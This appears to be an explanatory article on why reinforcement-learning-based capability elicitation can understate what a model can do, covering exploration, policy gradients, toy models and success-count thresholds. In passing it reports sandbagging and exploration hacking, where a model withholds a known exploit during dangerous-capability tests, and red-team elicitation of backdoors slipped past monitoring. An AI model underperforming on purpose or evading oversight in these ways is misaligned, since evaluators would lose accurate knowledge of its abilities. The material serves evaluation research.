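# When reinforcement learning understates what a model can do: delayed payoffs, risky exploration and capability elicitation

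## Reinforcement learning as a way to measure what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, as distinct from what it usually does. Developers, government institutes and outside auditors run these evaluations before a model's release, mostly to look for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as exploiting software flaws or troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous viruses. If a model scores high, the company may have to add safeguards or hold the model back. A low score often serves as grounds for release.

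Low scores are harder to interpret than high ones. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed with one set of instructions, one set of tools and as many attempts as the budget allowed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that more than 100 participants discussed in May 2026, states that the worst behaviour a safety assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

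But deciding whether to release a model requires an upper bound on what it can do, and a test score gives only a lower bound. Evaluators therefore try to get the highest score they can, hoping it is close to the best the model could achieve. One way to do this is to train the model on the task by reinforcement learning. The model makes attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. This often raises the score, but it can miss an ability altogether because the training learns only from what the model happens to try.

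### From a test to a claim about risk

In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Josh Clymer defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that finds an upper bound on a model's score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. He breaks the procedure into four steps, and his example is a company that wants to write software with a model it does not trust.

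The company begins with a risk metric, here the number of backdoors (hidden flaws that let an attacker in later) that the model inserts into the company's code over the whole deployment. Researchers can't wait to count backdoors in the real deployment, so they construct a proxy task, a set of programming problems in which the model tries to slip a backdoor past the monitoring that the company will use. In the next step, called elicitation, a red team (people who play the attacker) prompts the model to carry out the most promising attacks they can devise. Finally, the researchers extrapolate from the proxy task results to a conservative estimate of the number of backdoors in the deployment.

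An error in the third step carries into the fourth. If the red team got only weak attacks out of a model capable of strong ones, the statistics that follow will carefully bound the wrong quantity. For this reason, Clymer treats elicitation as a substitution. The red team stands in for an outsider who might prompt, equip or retrain the model to do harm, or for the model itself, which might behave differently once deployed. The red team has to be at least as dangerous as whatever it replaces.

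### Showing an ability and having one

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) informally distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" excludes any prompt that supplies the ability itself. For example, if the task is to translate single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

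This definition makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since a prompt nobody has thought of might bring it out. The definition is also narrow, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, because it excludes abilities that a little more training would produce. If anyone can download a model's weights, an evaluator has to consider those abilities too, because the people who download the model can train it. For an evaluator, then, a capability is the performance a model could reach on a task with the prompting, tools and moderate extra training that the evaluator is considering.

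How much training counts as moderate is a matter of choice, and developers tend to be vague about it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to fine-tune its models on the ability being tested and to match the effort to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers gave that passage 75% and suggested that the developer specify those resources and how much computing power it uses for fine-tuning.

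Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out the best performance a model can give on a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluation obtains and the best the model could give. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, connects this gap with the familiar observation that models that fail when simply asked a question often succeed with better tools and a better set-up.

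### Prompts, demonstrations and rewards

Prompting takes the fewest resources of any elicitation method. Without changing the model's weights, the evaluator rewords the instructions, gives the model a command line or a web browser, or wraps it in a scaffold. A scaffold is a program that feeds the model the results of its actions and helps it through a long task.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model to imitate good solutions that the evaluator has collected. This works well where good solutions exist, and Greenblatt and colleagues often needed only a handful. The result is also easy to interpret. As Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains, imitation brings the model up to the level of the demonstrations or to the limit of its own capacity to imitate them, whichever is lower. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on the moves of chess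 grandmasters. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, its true ability was probably below that level to begin with. A model that plays as well as a grandmaster may have been capable of better play that the demonstrations could not bring out.

Imitation is therefore limited by the demonstrations available. For some tasks, they are too expensive to collect. Modern reasoning models, for example, write very long chains of reasoning before they answer, and people cannot produce those in bulk. For other tasks, human demonstrations exist but show a poor method for a machine. Clymer cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did. A model trained to work like the experts might well do worse.

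Evaluators use reinforcement learning when a person or program can grade an answer but nobody can write one good enough for the model to copy. A set of software tests may be enough to do the grading. In Greenblatt and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the only signal was a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

### One training step

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming problem that has a hidden set of tests. Each complete attempt, from the prompt to the end, is called a *rollout*, and it can be a few lines of code or several hours of commands. The rollouts differ because the model gives every possible next action a probability and then draws one at random. The model is called a *policy* when it is viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation.

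The grader runs the tests. Say the second and sixth rollouts pass and the other six fail, so that the rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. Subtracting the mean from each reward gives the rollout's *advantage*, which is how much better it did than the policy's average from the same starting point:

- for each of the two passes, 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- for each of the six failures, 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

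The training algorithm then adjusts the weights. Writing *x* for the prompt, *yᵢ* for the *i*-th rollout, *Aᵢ* for its advantage and π for the policy, the simplest version of the adjustment is

change in weights ∝ Σᵢ *Aᵢ* · ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*)

where ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*) is the direction in which to move the weights so as to make that rollout more likely. A positive advantage moves them that way and a negative one moves them back. Every action in a passing rollout gets the same push of +0.75, including any that did nothing to help. The eight rollouts have then served their purpose, and the next round begins with fresh ones from the slightly altered model. (Scoring each attempt against the mean of its own group is the distinctive feature of a widely used method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO.)

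This is *on-policy* training because the attempts come from the current version of the model. Redwood Research uses "off-policy" for data that come from elsewhere, such as a human expert or another model. On-policy training has a good record. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, reached that strength by learning from games it generated itself.

It also depends entirely on *exploration*, which means trying actions whose value training has not yet established. In the step above, the only exploration is the randomness in the draw. If all eight rollouts fail, the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the weights don't change. If the policy would take some excellent action in only one rollout out of 10,000, a batch of eight has about one chance in 1,250 of containing it, and the formula has no term for actions that weren't sampled.

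The combined effect of thousands of such steps is harder to determine than the effect of one. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published this month by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and co-authors from several laboratories, offers a formal framework for part of this question. It sets out to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. Researchers also disagree about how far on-policy training can carry a model beyond its starting point. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports a result against what it describes as a growing consensus that such training only shifts probability towards solutions already within a model's reach. With mismatched, wrong draft solutions added to the context, the same kind of training let a model solve competition mathematics problems that it had missed even when allowed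 many attempts. If this result holds more widely, the capabilities an evaluator finds will depend considerably on how they set up the training.

### An ability that training passes over

An agent might be given eight hours to repair a large, badly documented program. It would do better if it spent the first hour building a test harness, a small tool that runs the program on hundreds of inputs and reports what broke, but the model usually starts editing at once. If none of its eight rollouts includes a harness, training can't reinforce building one. If one rollout does, the model may have had so little practice that the harness has bugs of its own, the hour is wasted and the repair fails. If three of the other seven rollouts pass, the mean reward is 0.375 and the rollout with the harness gets an advantage of −0.375. Training then makes building a harness less likely, even though a model that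 had learned to build and use one properly would have beaten all the other rollouts.

Training then settles on quick edits, which the model learns to do rather well. The score rises and then levels off at, say, 45%. The evaluator has to decide whether 45% is about the best the model could do or only the best it could do with its initial approach.

A similar ambiguity affects a real evaluation. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars could make OpenAI's gpt-oss. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. Scores on the professional-level challenges changed by less than the margin of error. In emulated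 company networks, the model solved nothing without hints. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Newer models have long since surpassed those scores, but the method is still a clear example of using reinforcement learning to look for the upper limit of what a model can do.

Even after training with a web browser, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. It also tended to give up on promising approaches too soon. The model may have sensibly learned that the web had little to offer on these puzzles, since the team had blocked sites with published solutions. Or, as in the harness example, it may have searched badly, gained nothing from it and so never learned to search well. The published figures fit both explanations. Wallace and colleagues also tried other methods, including imitation of a stronger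 model's successful attempts, but none added more than four percentage points, which is some evidence of a real limit. They grant that they may have fallen short of the maximum and attribute this to small training sets, simple tools and missing knowledge, without listing poor exploration as a cause.

A model can also score low because it is *sandbagging*, which *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines as deliberate underperformance. A model might do this on a dangerous-capability test to avoid restrictions on its deployment. Reinforcement learning would not necessarily expose sandbagging, since the model could avoid ever taking the actions that training would reward, a strategy known as exploration hacking. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that picked up an unknown flaw in the Linux operating system during its early training. Rewarding the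 model for breaking into Linux machines would accomplish little if it reliably avoided using the flaw.

Unlike that model, which already has the winning move and withholds it, the agent with the buggy harness is withholding nothing. It would build a harness every time if someone told it to, though the first few might be bad. Clymer says he worries about "more boring failures" of elicitation than strategic interference by the model, and the agent's failure is one of these. Evidence that a model is honest, or too weak to scheme, doesn't rule it out.

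## Why a good action can look bad while a model is learning

How good an action is depends on what the model does next, so the test harness was a bad choice for the unpractised repair agent but would have been a good one for a practised agent. Reinforcement learning theory therefore defines two values for each action, one under the current policy and one under the best policy, and on-policy training uses only the first.

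### Two values for one action

Write *s* for a situation, meaning everything the model has seen and done so far in the rollout, and *a* for a possible next action. The two values are:

- Q^π(s, a), the average reward if the model takes *a* now and then continues with its current policy π
- Q*(s, a), the average reward if the model takes *a* now and then continues as well as possible

A policy's *follow-through* is what it does after an action. Q* is never lower than Q^π, and the gap between them is the reward that better follow-through would add. A chess beginner who gives up a queen to open an attack will usually lose, though a master might win from the same position.

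With a language model, "as well as possible" needs a limit. Without one, the best policy would simply type the correct answer to every problem, and no preparatory step would be worth taking. An evaluator wants to know how good an action would be if the model learned to follow it up well, so "the best policy" here means the best one the model could learn in a moderate amount of training.

V^π(s) is the expected reward from situation *s*, found by averaging Q^π over the actions the policy might take. The advantage of an action is A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). We can estimate the advantage from samples by subtracting the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, as in the example with eight attempts.

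Suppose that the policy has a separate adjustable number θ(s, a) for every action in every situation, and that it converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function, as language models do when they choose the next token. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, derive how the average reward J changes with each number. Leaving out a constant, the result is

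∂J/∂θ(s, a) = d^π(s) · π(a | s) · A^π(s, a)

where d^π(s) is how often the policy reaches the situation and π(a | s) is how often it then takes the action. All three factors describe the current policy. Q* does not appear.

The gradient correctly measures the effect of a very small change in the agent's behavior. If the agent builds harnesses slightly more often but otherwise behaves as before, the extra harnesses will also have bugs, and its average reward will fall.

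More data does not help either. When a rollout contains the action, its reward is one random draw from a distribution whose mean is Q^π, so more rollouts make the estimate of Q^π more precise but bring it no closer to Q*. If an action has a high Q* but a Q^π below the policy's average, training will tend to make it rarer, and will do so more reliably with larger batches.

Changing the baseline makes no difference either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, describes the older method, in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward the policy is likely to earn. This prediction is the baseline, whereas GRPO uses the group's mean reward. Both methods compare the model with its usual performance, and both score an action by how well the model currently follows through on it.

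### Walking along a cliff

The best-known example comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reinforcement learning textbook. As R Documentation's *Cliff Walking Gridworld MDP* describes it, a walker crosses a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The squares between those corners are a cliff. The walker loses 1 point for every move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start.

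The shortest path runs along the edge and takes 13 moves, while a detour along the top row takes 17. A walker that always moved as it intended would save four points by taking the shorter path.

In the textbook's experiment, though, the walker explores by making a random move 10% of the time. A quarter of those moves go downwards, so each square beside the cliff carries a 2.5% risk of a fall. With ten such squares, about 22% of crossings end in a fall. Once falls and repeated crossings are included, the walker loses roughly 50 points per episode on the edge path and a little over 20 on the detour.

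Two learning methods, SARSA and Q-learning, come to different conclusions about this grid. Both keep a table of estimated values and update the entry for each action after taking it. They differ in what they add to the reward *r* that the move has just earned:

- SARSA uses r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the walker really takes next, random moves included.
- Q-learning uses r + max Q(s′, ·), the value of the best next action in the table, whatever the walker does.

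SARSA, an on-policy method, learns the safe detour, while Q-learning, which is off-policy, learns the values of the shorter path along the edge. Because Q-learning still makes random moves during training, it falls more often and earns less reward than SARSA. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, attributes the difference to exploration. After an exploratory move, an on-policy method has to pass back the value of that inferior move, whereas an off-policy method can pass back the value of the best one.

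The edge path is *risky under exploration*, meaning that it leads to good results if the walker acts well afterwards but bad ones if the walker makes the errors of a learner. The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs. Going there may be part of the optimal policy, but it is dangerous for a robot that sometimes moves at random.

As the exploration noise shrinks, falls become rarer and the value of the edge path under the current policy rises. If the experimenter reduces the noise gradually, both methods end up on the edge. The switch comes late because a path one row above the edge is only two moves longer, and by a rough count the edge path becomes better only when fewer than about one move in 130 is random. SARSA also has to try the edge occasionally to learn that it has become safe, and less noise means fewer trials. If the noise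 drops too quickly, the walker may stay on the detour.

SARSA is right to prefer the detour away from the cliff if the walker will always make a random move one time in ten. A low Q^π understates what a model could do if the model's errors are a temporary stage of learning rather than a permanent limit. On the grid, the experimenter can reduce the rate of random moves. But a language model that handles a tool badly may need practice to improve, and it gets that practice only by choosing the tool.

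### A tool that the model cannot yet use well

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can play out. Suppose a model can answer a question directly, which succeeds 40% of the time. It can also write a simulation and read the answer off that. This tool route succeeds 90% of the time if the model uses the tool well and never if it uses it badly. Let *p* be the probability that the model chooses the tool route, and *q* the probability that it then uses the tool well. Its average success rate is

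J = 0.4(1 − p) + 0.9pq

The maximum is 90%, reached when *p* and *q* are both 1. The tool route has a Q* of 0.9, but its Q^π is only 0.9q, so it beats the direct answer only if *q* is above 4/9 (about 0.44).

Now give *p* and *q* a logit each, an unbounded number that training can adjust and that a fixed formula converts into a probability. The gradients are

- for choosing the tool route, p(1 − p)(0.9q − 0.4)
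- for using the tool well, 0.9pq(1 − q)

The gradient for choosing the route is negative until *q* passes 0.44, so training penalises the route even though it is the way to reach 90%. The gradient for skill is always positive, but it contains the factor *p* because the model learns about the tool only in rollouts that use it. The outcome depends on how far *p* falls before *q* passes 0.44.

With exact gradients and very small steps, it is possible to work this out on paper. Dividing one gradient by the other removes time from the problem, and integrating gives a quantity that stays constant throughout training:

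ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − [ln(q/(1 − q)) + 5/(1 − q) + 4/q] / 9

The low point of *p* comes when *q* = 4/9. Starting from p = 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Starting skill, q | Lowest value of p | Batches of eight that include the tool route at the low point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 5% | 1 in 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 1 in 18 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.02 | 2 in 10 billion | 1 in 700 million |

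In every row, *p* eventually recovers and the model reaches 90%, since the gradient for skill never quite reaches zero. But the drop in *p* is extremely sensitive to the starting skill. The low point of *p* shrinks exponentially as the term 4/q grows, and 4/q grows without limit as *q* approaches zero.

In the third row, an evaluator would see the success rate start at 36%, climb to 40% and stay there. With a step size of 1, the model needs on the order of 100,000 updates to get through the dip. An evaluator who stopped before then would have an ordinary learning curve that had levelled off at less than half the success rate the model could reach.

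Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, trace plateaus in deep reinforcement learning to a similar coupling. An agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from next, so what it is already good at affects what it practises. Under conditions they specify, the agent learns one thing at a time, with a series of plateaus, even where learning several things in parallel would be better. A flat stretch in the learning curve is therefore weak evidence that learning has finished.

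Real training estimates its gradients from rollouts, so whether tool use can recover from its low point depends on how many rollouts are sampled. If *p* falls to 0.7%, 100,000 rollouts would contain about 700 attempts with the tool, which is plenty for recovery. If *p* falls to 2 in 10 billion, they would almost certainly contain none.

The calculation supports both the view that the limit is minor and the view that it is serious, because neglect depends on the model's starting skill and the sampling budget. In the upper rows, a model that is already passable with a tool loses little, and a somewhat larger budget makes up for it. The lower rows show a more serious limit, which matters because dangerous-capability evaluations often test skills that a model has had little occasion to practise.

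It also suggests that when a model is still bad at using a tool, improving its skill would help more than getting it to try the tool more often. In the third row, where *q* starts at 0.05, doubling that starting skill to 0.1 raises the low point of *p* about 75-fold. Starting *p* at 0.5 instead of 0.1, which makes the model five times as likely to try the tool at first, raises the low point only about 22-fold, to 0.2%.

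Part of the neglect comes from the update rule. Agarwal and colleagues also analyse the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to cancel out how rarely the policy reaches a situation. In the tool example, the two updates become 0.9q − 0.4 and 0.9, so skill improves at a rate that no longer depends on *p*. If *q* starts at 0.02, *p* falls only to 3.7%. This version is still on-policy and still penalises the route at first, but it gets through the dip quickly. The result assumes exact gradients. Gradients estimated from rollouts would be noisy, since at the start the model uses the tool well in only one attempt out of 500.

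The model in this example is much simpler than a real one. In a language model, the same weights affect the choice of a tool, skill in using it, and thousands of other tasks. Practice with one tool might improve the use of another, which would help *q* rise even as *p* fell. A penalty might spread in the same way, making a model that had done badly with simulations less likely to write any code.

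### Does training recover in the end?

A general theorem underlies the recovery in the tool example. Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent with the softmax function converges to the best possible policy if every action in every situation has its own adjustable number, the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough, and training has some chance of starting from each situation. They left open whether it still converges without that last condition. The condition usually fails in language model training because a rollout begins at the prompt, so the model can reach the middle of a repair only through its own actions.

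Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to language model agents. They found that REINFORCE, the simple update described above, can reach the global optimum in tasks without discounting when it uses group-relative advantages. Using the same advantages with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular method that limits the size of each update, removes PPO's guarantee of steady improvement. What an evaluator can infer from a long training run therefore depends on the algorithm.

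But a guarantee that training eventually converges may be of no use when the training budget is limited. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (2025), a study of training with automatically checkable rewards, summarises earlier theory for small problems: points where the gradient vanishes are often globally optimal, and plain gradient ascent reaches them at a predictable if slow rate. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs problems where convergence is much slower. In these, the number of steps grows as the number of situations raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with how far ahead rewards are counted, even with exact gradients and a favourable starting point. These are worst cases and don't show how long a typical run takes, but they mean there is no general guarantee that training will have recovered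 by the time an evaluator stops it.

Training can also get stuck permanently if the policy has too few adjustable numbers. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with two states, left and right. Staying on the left carries a penalty of 1 per period, staying on the right carries none, and each move between them carries a penalty of 2. If future penalties count for enough, the best policy is to go right and stay there. Suppose the policy has a single parameter θ, the probability of choosing "right" in either state. When θ is small, an agent that goes right will probably come straight back, with a penalty of 2 each way, so going right looks worse than staying left. Gradient descent on the total penalty then lowers θ to zero and leaves it there. This happens even without exploration noise or sampling error, and even though setting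 θ to 1 would give the best policy.

The trap disappears if the agent has a separate probability for each state, because it can then learn to stay on the right without becoming more likely to leave the left. Bhandari and Russo's general condition for avoiding such traps is, roughly, that the learner must be able to represent any better policy that the standard improvement method would produce. A large neural network is far more flexible than a single number, so it probably escapes many traps of this kind. But it shares weights across situations, so the theorem for separate probabilities doesn't cover it.

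### Four ways to miss a good action

The tool route is *sampled but undervalued*. Training samples it, estimates its Q^π correctly, and makes it rarer because the model handles the steps that follow poorly. SARSA undervalues the edge of the cliff for the same reason. A remedy has to improve how the model handles those later steps or value the action in some other way.

An action can also be *never sampled*, because d^π(s) or π(a | s) in the gradient formula is so close to zero that the action doesn't turn up within the budget. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how this can persist when an on-policy agent wrongly rates another course of action as worse than its current one. The agent learns the true value of the actions it takes, but it may never try the other course and so never correct the error.

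Such an agent can look as though it has finished learning. Agarwal and colleagues studied a chain of situations with a reward only at the far end. If the policy gives the correct action a probability below one in four at each step, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, even though the policy is far from optimal. They note that a gradient can be small either because the policy is nearly optimal or because it doesn't visit the advantageous situations often enough. The second cause is a particular concern for agents because they are unlikely to sample a long sequence of correct actions. Some algorithms that explore small problems systematically can solve the same chain in a manageable number of attempts, so this isn't a limit on learning in general.

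A different problem arises when the model follows through well enough for the action to raise the average reward, but training credits the wrong steps. The action is then *valued but credited poorly*. Working out which actions in a rollout caused its reward is called credit assignment, and the simplest update doesn't attempt it.

*RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026), which trains agents to carry out long tasks with satellite and aerial images, gives an example. An agent makes an error, notices it from the feedback, corrects it and finishes the task. Because it took a roundabout path, its rollout scores below the others in the group and gets a negative advantage. Training applies that penalty to every turn, including the correction, so the agent learns not to correct its errors. Training also rewards faulty turns in a successful rollout with a positive advantage. The paper proposes setting the advantage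 of such turns to zero.

Delayed rewards can make matters worse by introducing an error into the estimate of Q^π, which was correct in the tool example. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) contains a toy problem in which the agent has one real choice between two actions and receives its rewards as sums over two steps. A standard value-estimation method leads the agent to choose the worse action, even with on-policy data and even if the agent starts with the best policy. A method designed for delayed rewards finds the better action.

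An evaluator can check whether training is assigning credit poorly or the action has low value for the current model by restarting the model many times from the same point, half the time just after the action and half the time after an alternative. If the restarts with the action earn more reward on average but training is still suppressing it, training is assigning credit poorly. If they earn less, the model can't yet follow up on the action well enough to benefit from it.

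Finally, an action's *benefit may come after the measurement ends*. Suppose the repair agent spends an hour writing notes and scripts that would halve the work on the next twenty repairs. If each rollout consists of a single repair, the reward doesn't count those savings. Even a perfect learner would skip the notes, because their Q* is also low under this reward. The test harness would have the same problem if the agent had ninety minutes instead of eight hours. The evaluator has to lengthen the task or reward the later benefit some other way, because more exploration won't help.

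An undervalued action can become one that the model no longer tries. Early in training, the model undervalues the tool route but still tries it once in ten attempts. As training continues, the route becomes so rare that no batch contains it. An evaluator who looked only at rollouts from the end of the run would conclude that the model had never tried the tool, when training had made it stop.

### What off-policy learning changes

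Off-policy learning evaluates one policy while acting with another. In the tool example, a method like Q-learning would value the tool route by the best way it had found to use the tool. It would need only enough good uses to establish that they succeed 90% of the time, even if *q* stayed below 0.44. With *q* at 0.02 and *p* at 0.1, the model uses the tool well about once in 500 rollouts, so 10,000 rollouts would provide about 20 examples.

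The usual objection to Q-learning on the cliff is that the walker falls more often during training. This matters less to an evaluator, who cares about the score at the end, and falls in a simulation use only computing time. The final test still has to match what Q-learning has learned, which is the best path for a walker that makes no random moves. If the walker keeps making random moves 10% of the time during the test, the path along the edge will score worse than the detour.

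The guarantee behind Q-learning also holds only if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. The learner therefore cannot learn the value of an action it never tries, unless someone supplies data that include it. Q-learning also tends to overestimate values, because taking the maximum over noisy estimates favours actions that have merely been lucky.

Scale adds further problems. The cliff grid has 48 squares and four moves, whereas a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each of many thousands of steps. No table could hold values for all of these choices, so a network has to estimate them. *What Broke & Why* notes that this network, called a critic, is usually about as large as the policy, roughly doubles the memory that a run needs, and can degrade the policy's updates without any obvious sign when its predictions drift.

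An alternative is to keep the policy gradient but train on rollouts from another source, weighting each rollout by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the source. These weights become unstable over long rollouts. If the current policy gives each token 1.01 times the probability the source did, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000, and one rollout can dominate the update.

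A step that the model being trained would waste can also earn credit if another model could make good use of it. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) trains a model to reason by adding a reward for each step based on how much the step helps a second policy, the prover, to solve the problem. When the reward used the prover's raw success rate after a step instead of the improvement due to the step, the model learned to begin every answer with the line "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The prover could often solve the problem after that line, just as it could have without it. Better answers would have earned more reward, but the model never got back to them, and the same thing happened in several training runs.

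## Before training: estimating whether the behaviour will be sampled

Training can't reinforce an action that never appears in the rollouts. Before starting a training run, an evaluator can sample the model many times to measure how often it succeeds. Multiplying that rate by the number of rollouts in the training budget gives a rough forecast of how many successes the model will be able to learn from.

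### Counting successes

The usual summary is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The evaluator doesn't know *p*, but can draw *n* attempts (at least *k* of them) and count the successes, *c*. The standard estimate is then

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 3 successes in 1,000 attempts, pass@1 is 0.3%, pass@8 is 2.4% and pass@100 is 27%. If training uses groups of eight, pass@8 is the chance that a group contains a success, and a group without one leaves the weights unchanged.

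Both formulas apply to one problem at a time, and a success rate averaged over many problems can be misleading. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a hundred problems might solve each of them 1% of the time, or it might always solve one and never solve the other 99. In the second case, all attempts within a group get the same reward, so the model learns nothing.

Success quickly becomes rare as tasks get longer. If a task requires n correct choices, any error causes failure, and each choice is independently correct with probability p, the success rate is p^n.

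| Required choices | Chance of getting each right | Success rate | Expected successes in 100,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 98 |
| 20 | 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 90% | 12% | about 12,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 38,000 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | about 37,000 |

These figures are too pessimistic because real agents often notice and repair their errors. But the table shows how strongly success depends on the reliability of each step. Over 100 choices, raising that reliability from 90% to 99% increases the number of successes in training from three to tens of thousands.

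If the untrained model never succeeds, the evaluator can still put an upper limit on its success rate. A model with success rate *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds roughly 3/n. So 3,000 failures rule out only rates above about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.1%, a run of 100,000 rollouts would still contain about 100 successes, so 3,000 failures don't show that the ability is out of reach.

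To find out whether training will discover a particular behaviour, the evaluator has to count only the successful rollouts that contain it. The model with the simulation tool in the previous section solved 40% of problems by answering directly, so its pass@k would be very high even if it never used the tool.

### How many successes training needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, worked this out for a small artificial world in which they knew every probability. A player has a key and a hammer to open a locked chest. The key normally works 80% of the time, but in one game in 20 the lock has changed and only the hammer will open it. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work.

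The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million such games, so they could control how often the training text showed a player switching to the hammer in time. They then ran reinforcement learning for about 100,000 attempts. Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned the switch when the text showed it in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, but none of 90 runs learned it when the text showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer. In those 90 runs, training reduced the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding the key.

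The expected number of successful groups, which the researchers calculated before training, predicted which runs would learn to switch to the hammer. A group is successful if at least one of its attempts switches to the hammer and wins. If a single attempt at problem *i* does this with probability qᵢ, a group of *N* attempts is successful with probability 1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N. Adding these probabilities over every group in the run gives the expected number. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 50% with about 35 expected successful groups, 10% with 10, and 90% with 80.

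We count successful groups rather than successful attempts because a second success in the same group adds little. With the same total number of attempts, 9 runs in 10 learned the switch using groups of 4 on many problems, but only 1 in 10 did using groups of 256 on 400 problems. Only about one problem in 20 called for the hammer, so 400 problems could supply only about 20 successful groups. When each of the 400 problems was shown eight times, which also meant eight times as many attempts, 10 runs in 10 learned the switch.

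In this world, a behaviour was "rare" if the budget was too small to find it. Every run had failed when the switch was sampled in 1 decision in 232, so Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues repeated the experiment with four and eight times the budget. Of the 20 new runs, 15 learned the switch, compared with 15.1 predicted from the count. By the same count, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of being learned.

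Near the threshold, the result of a single training run is unreliable. Of 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 learned it for some. An evaluator who ran training once and saw no improvement could easily have been unlucky. Splitting the budget among several restarts doesn't help. As the number of restarts rose from one to eight, the number of cases (out of 10) in which any run succeeded fell from nine to three.

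The threshold of 35 successful groups probably won't apply to a frontier model. The models tested had at most 85 million parameters, and changing the training recipe moved the threshold. With a lower learning rate, for example, a run needed two to three times as many successful groups. Counting successful groups still predicted the outcome better than counting attempts or problems across 12 changes of recipe and 910 further runs.

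Experiments on larger models show broadly the same dependence on the starting rate. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation and rewarded only the exact words.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
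| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model did worst because it never produced the quotation in the first place, so size is no substitute for measuring the rate.

The starting rate does not fully determine how well training works either. Clay and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its success rate rose only from 3.9% to 10.2%, although the quotation had started slightly lower and reached 99.9%. The AIME rates are based on 128 samples each, with 5 and 13 correct answers, so the true starting rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 9%. Even so, nothing suggests that the model came close to mastering the problem.

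If the base model never solves a task, the choice of algorithm may not matter. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four methods on such a task, and all four stayed at a success rate of zero, including two that trained for about five times as long as the others. All four succeeded on an easier version, which the base model solved about 20% of the time. A different reward can sometimes get training started. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), giving credit for partly correct programs raised a model's success rate above zero.

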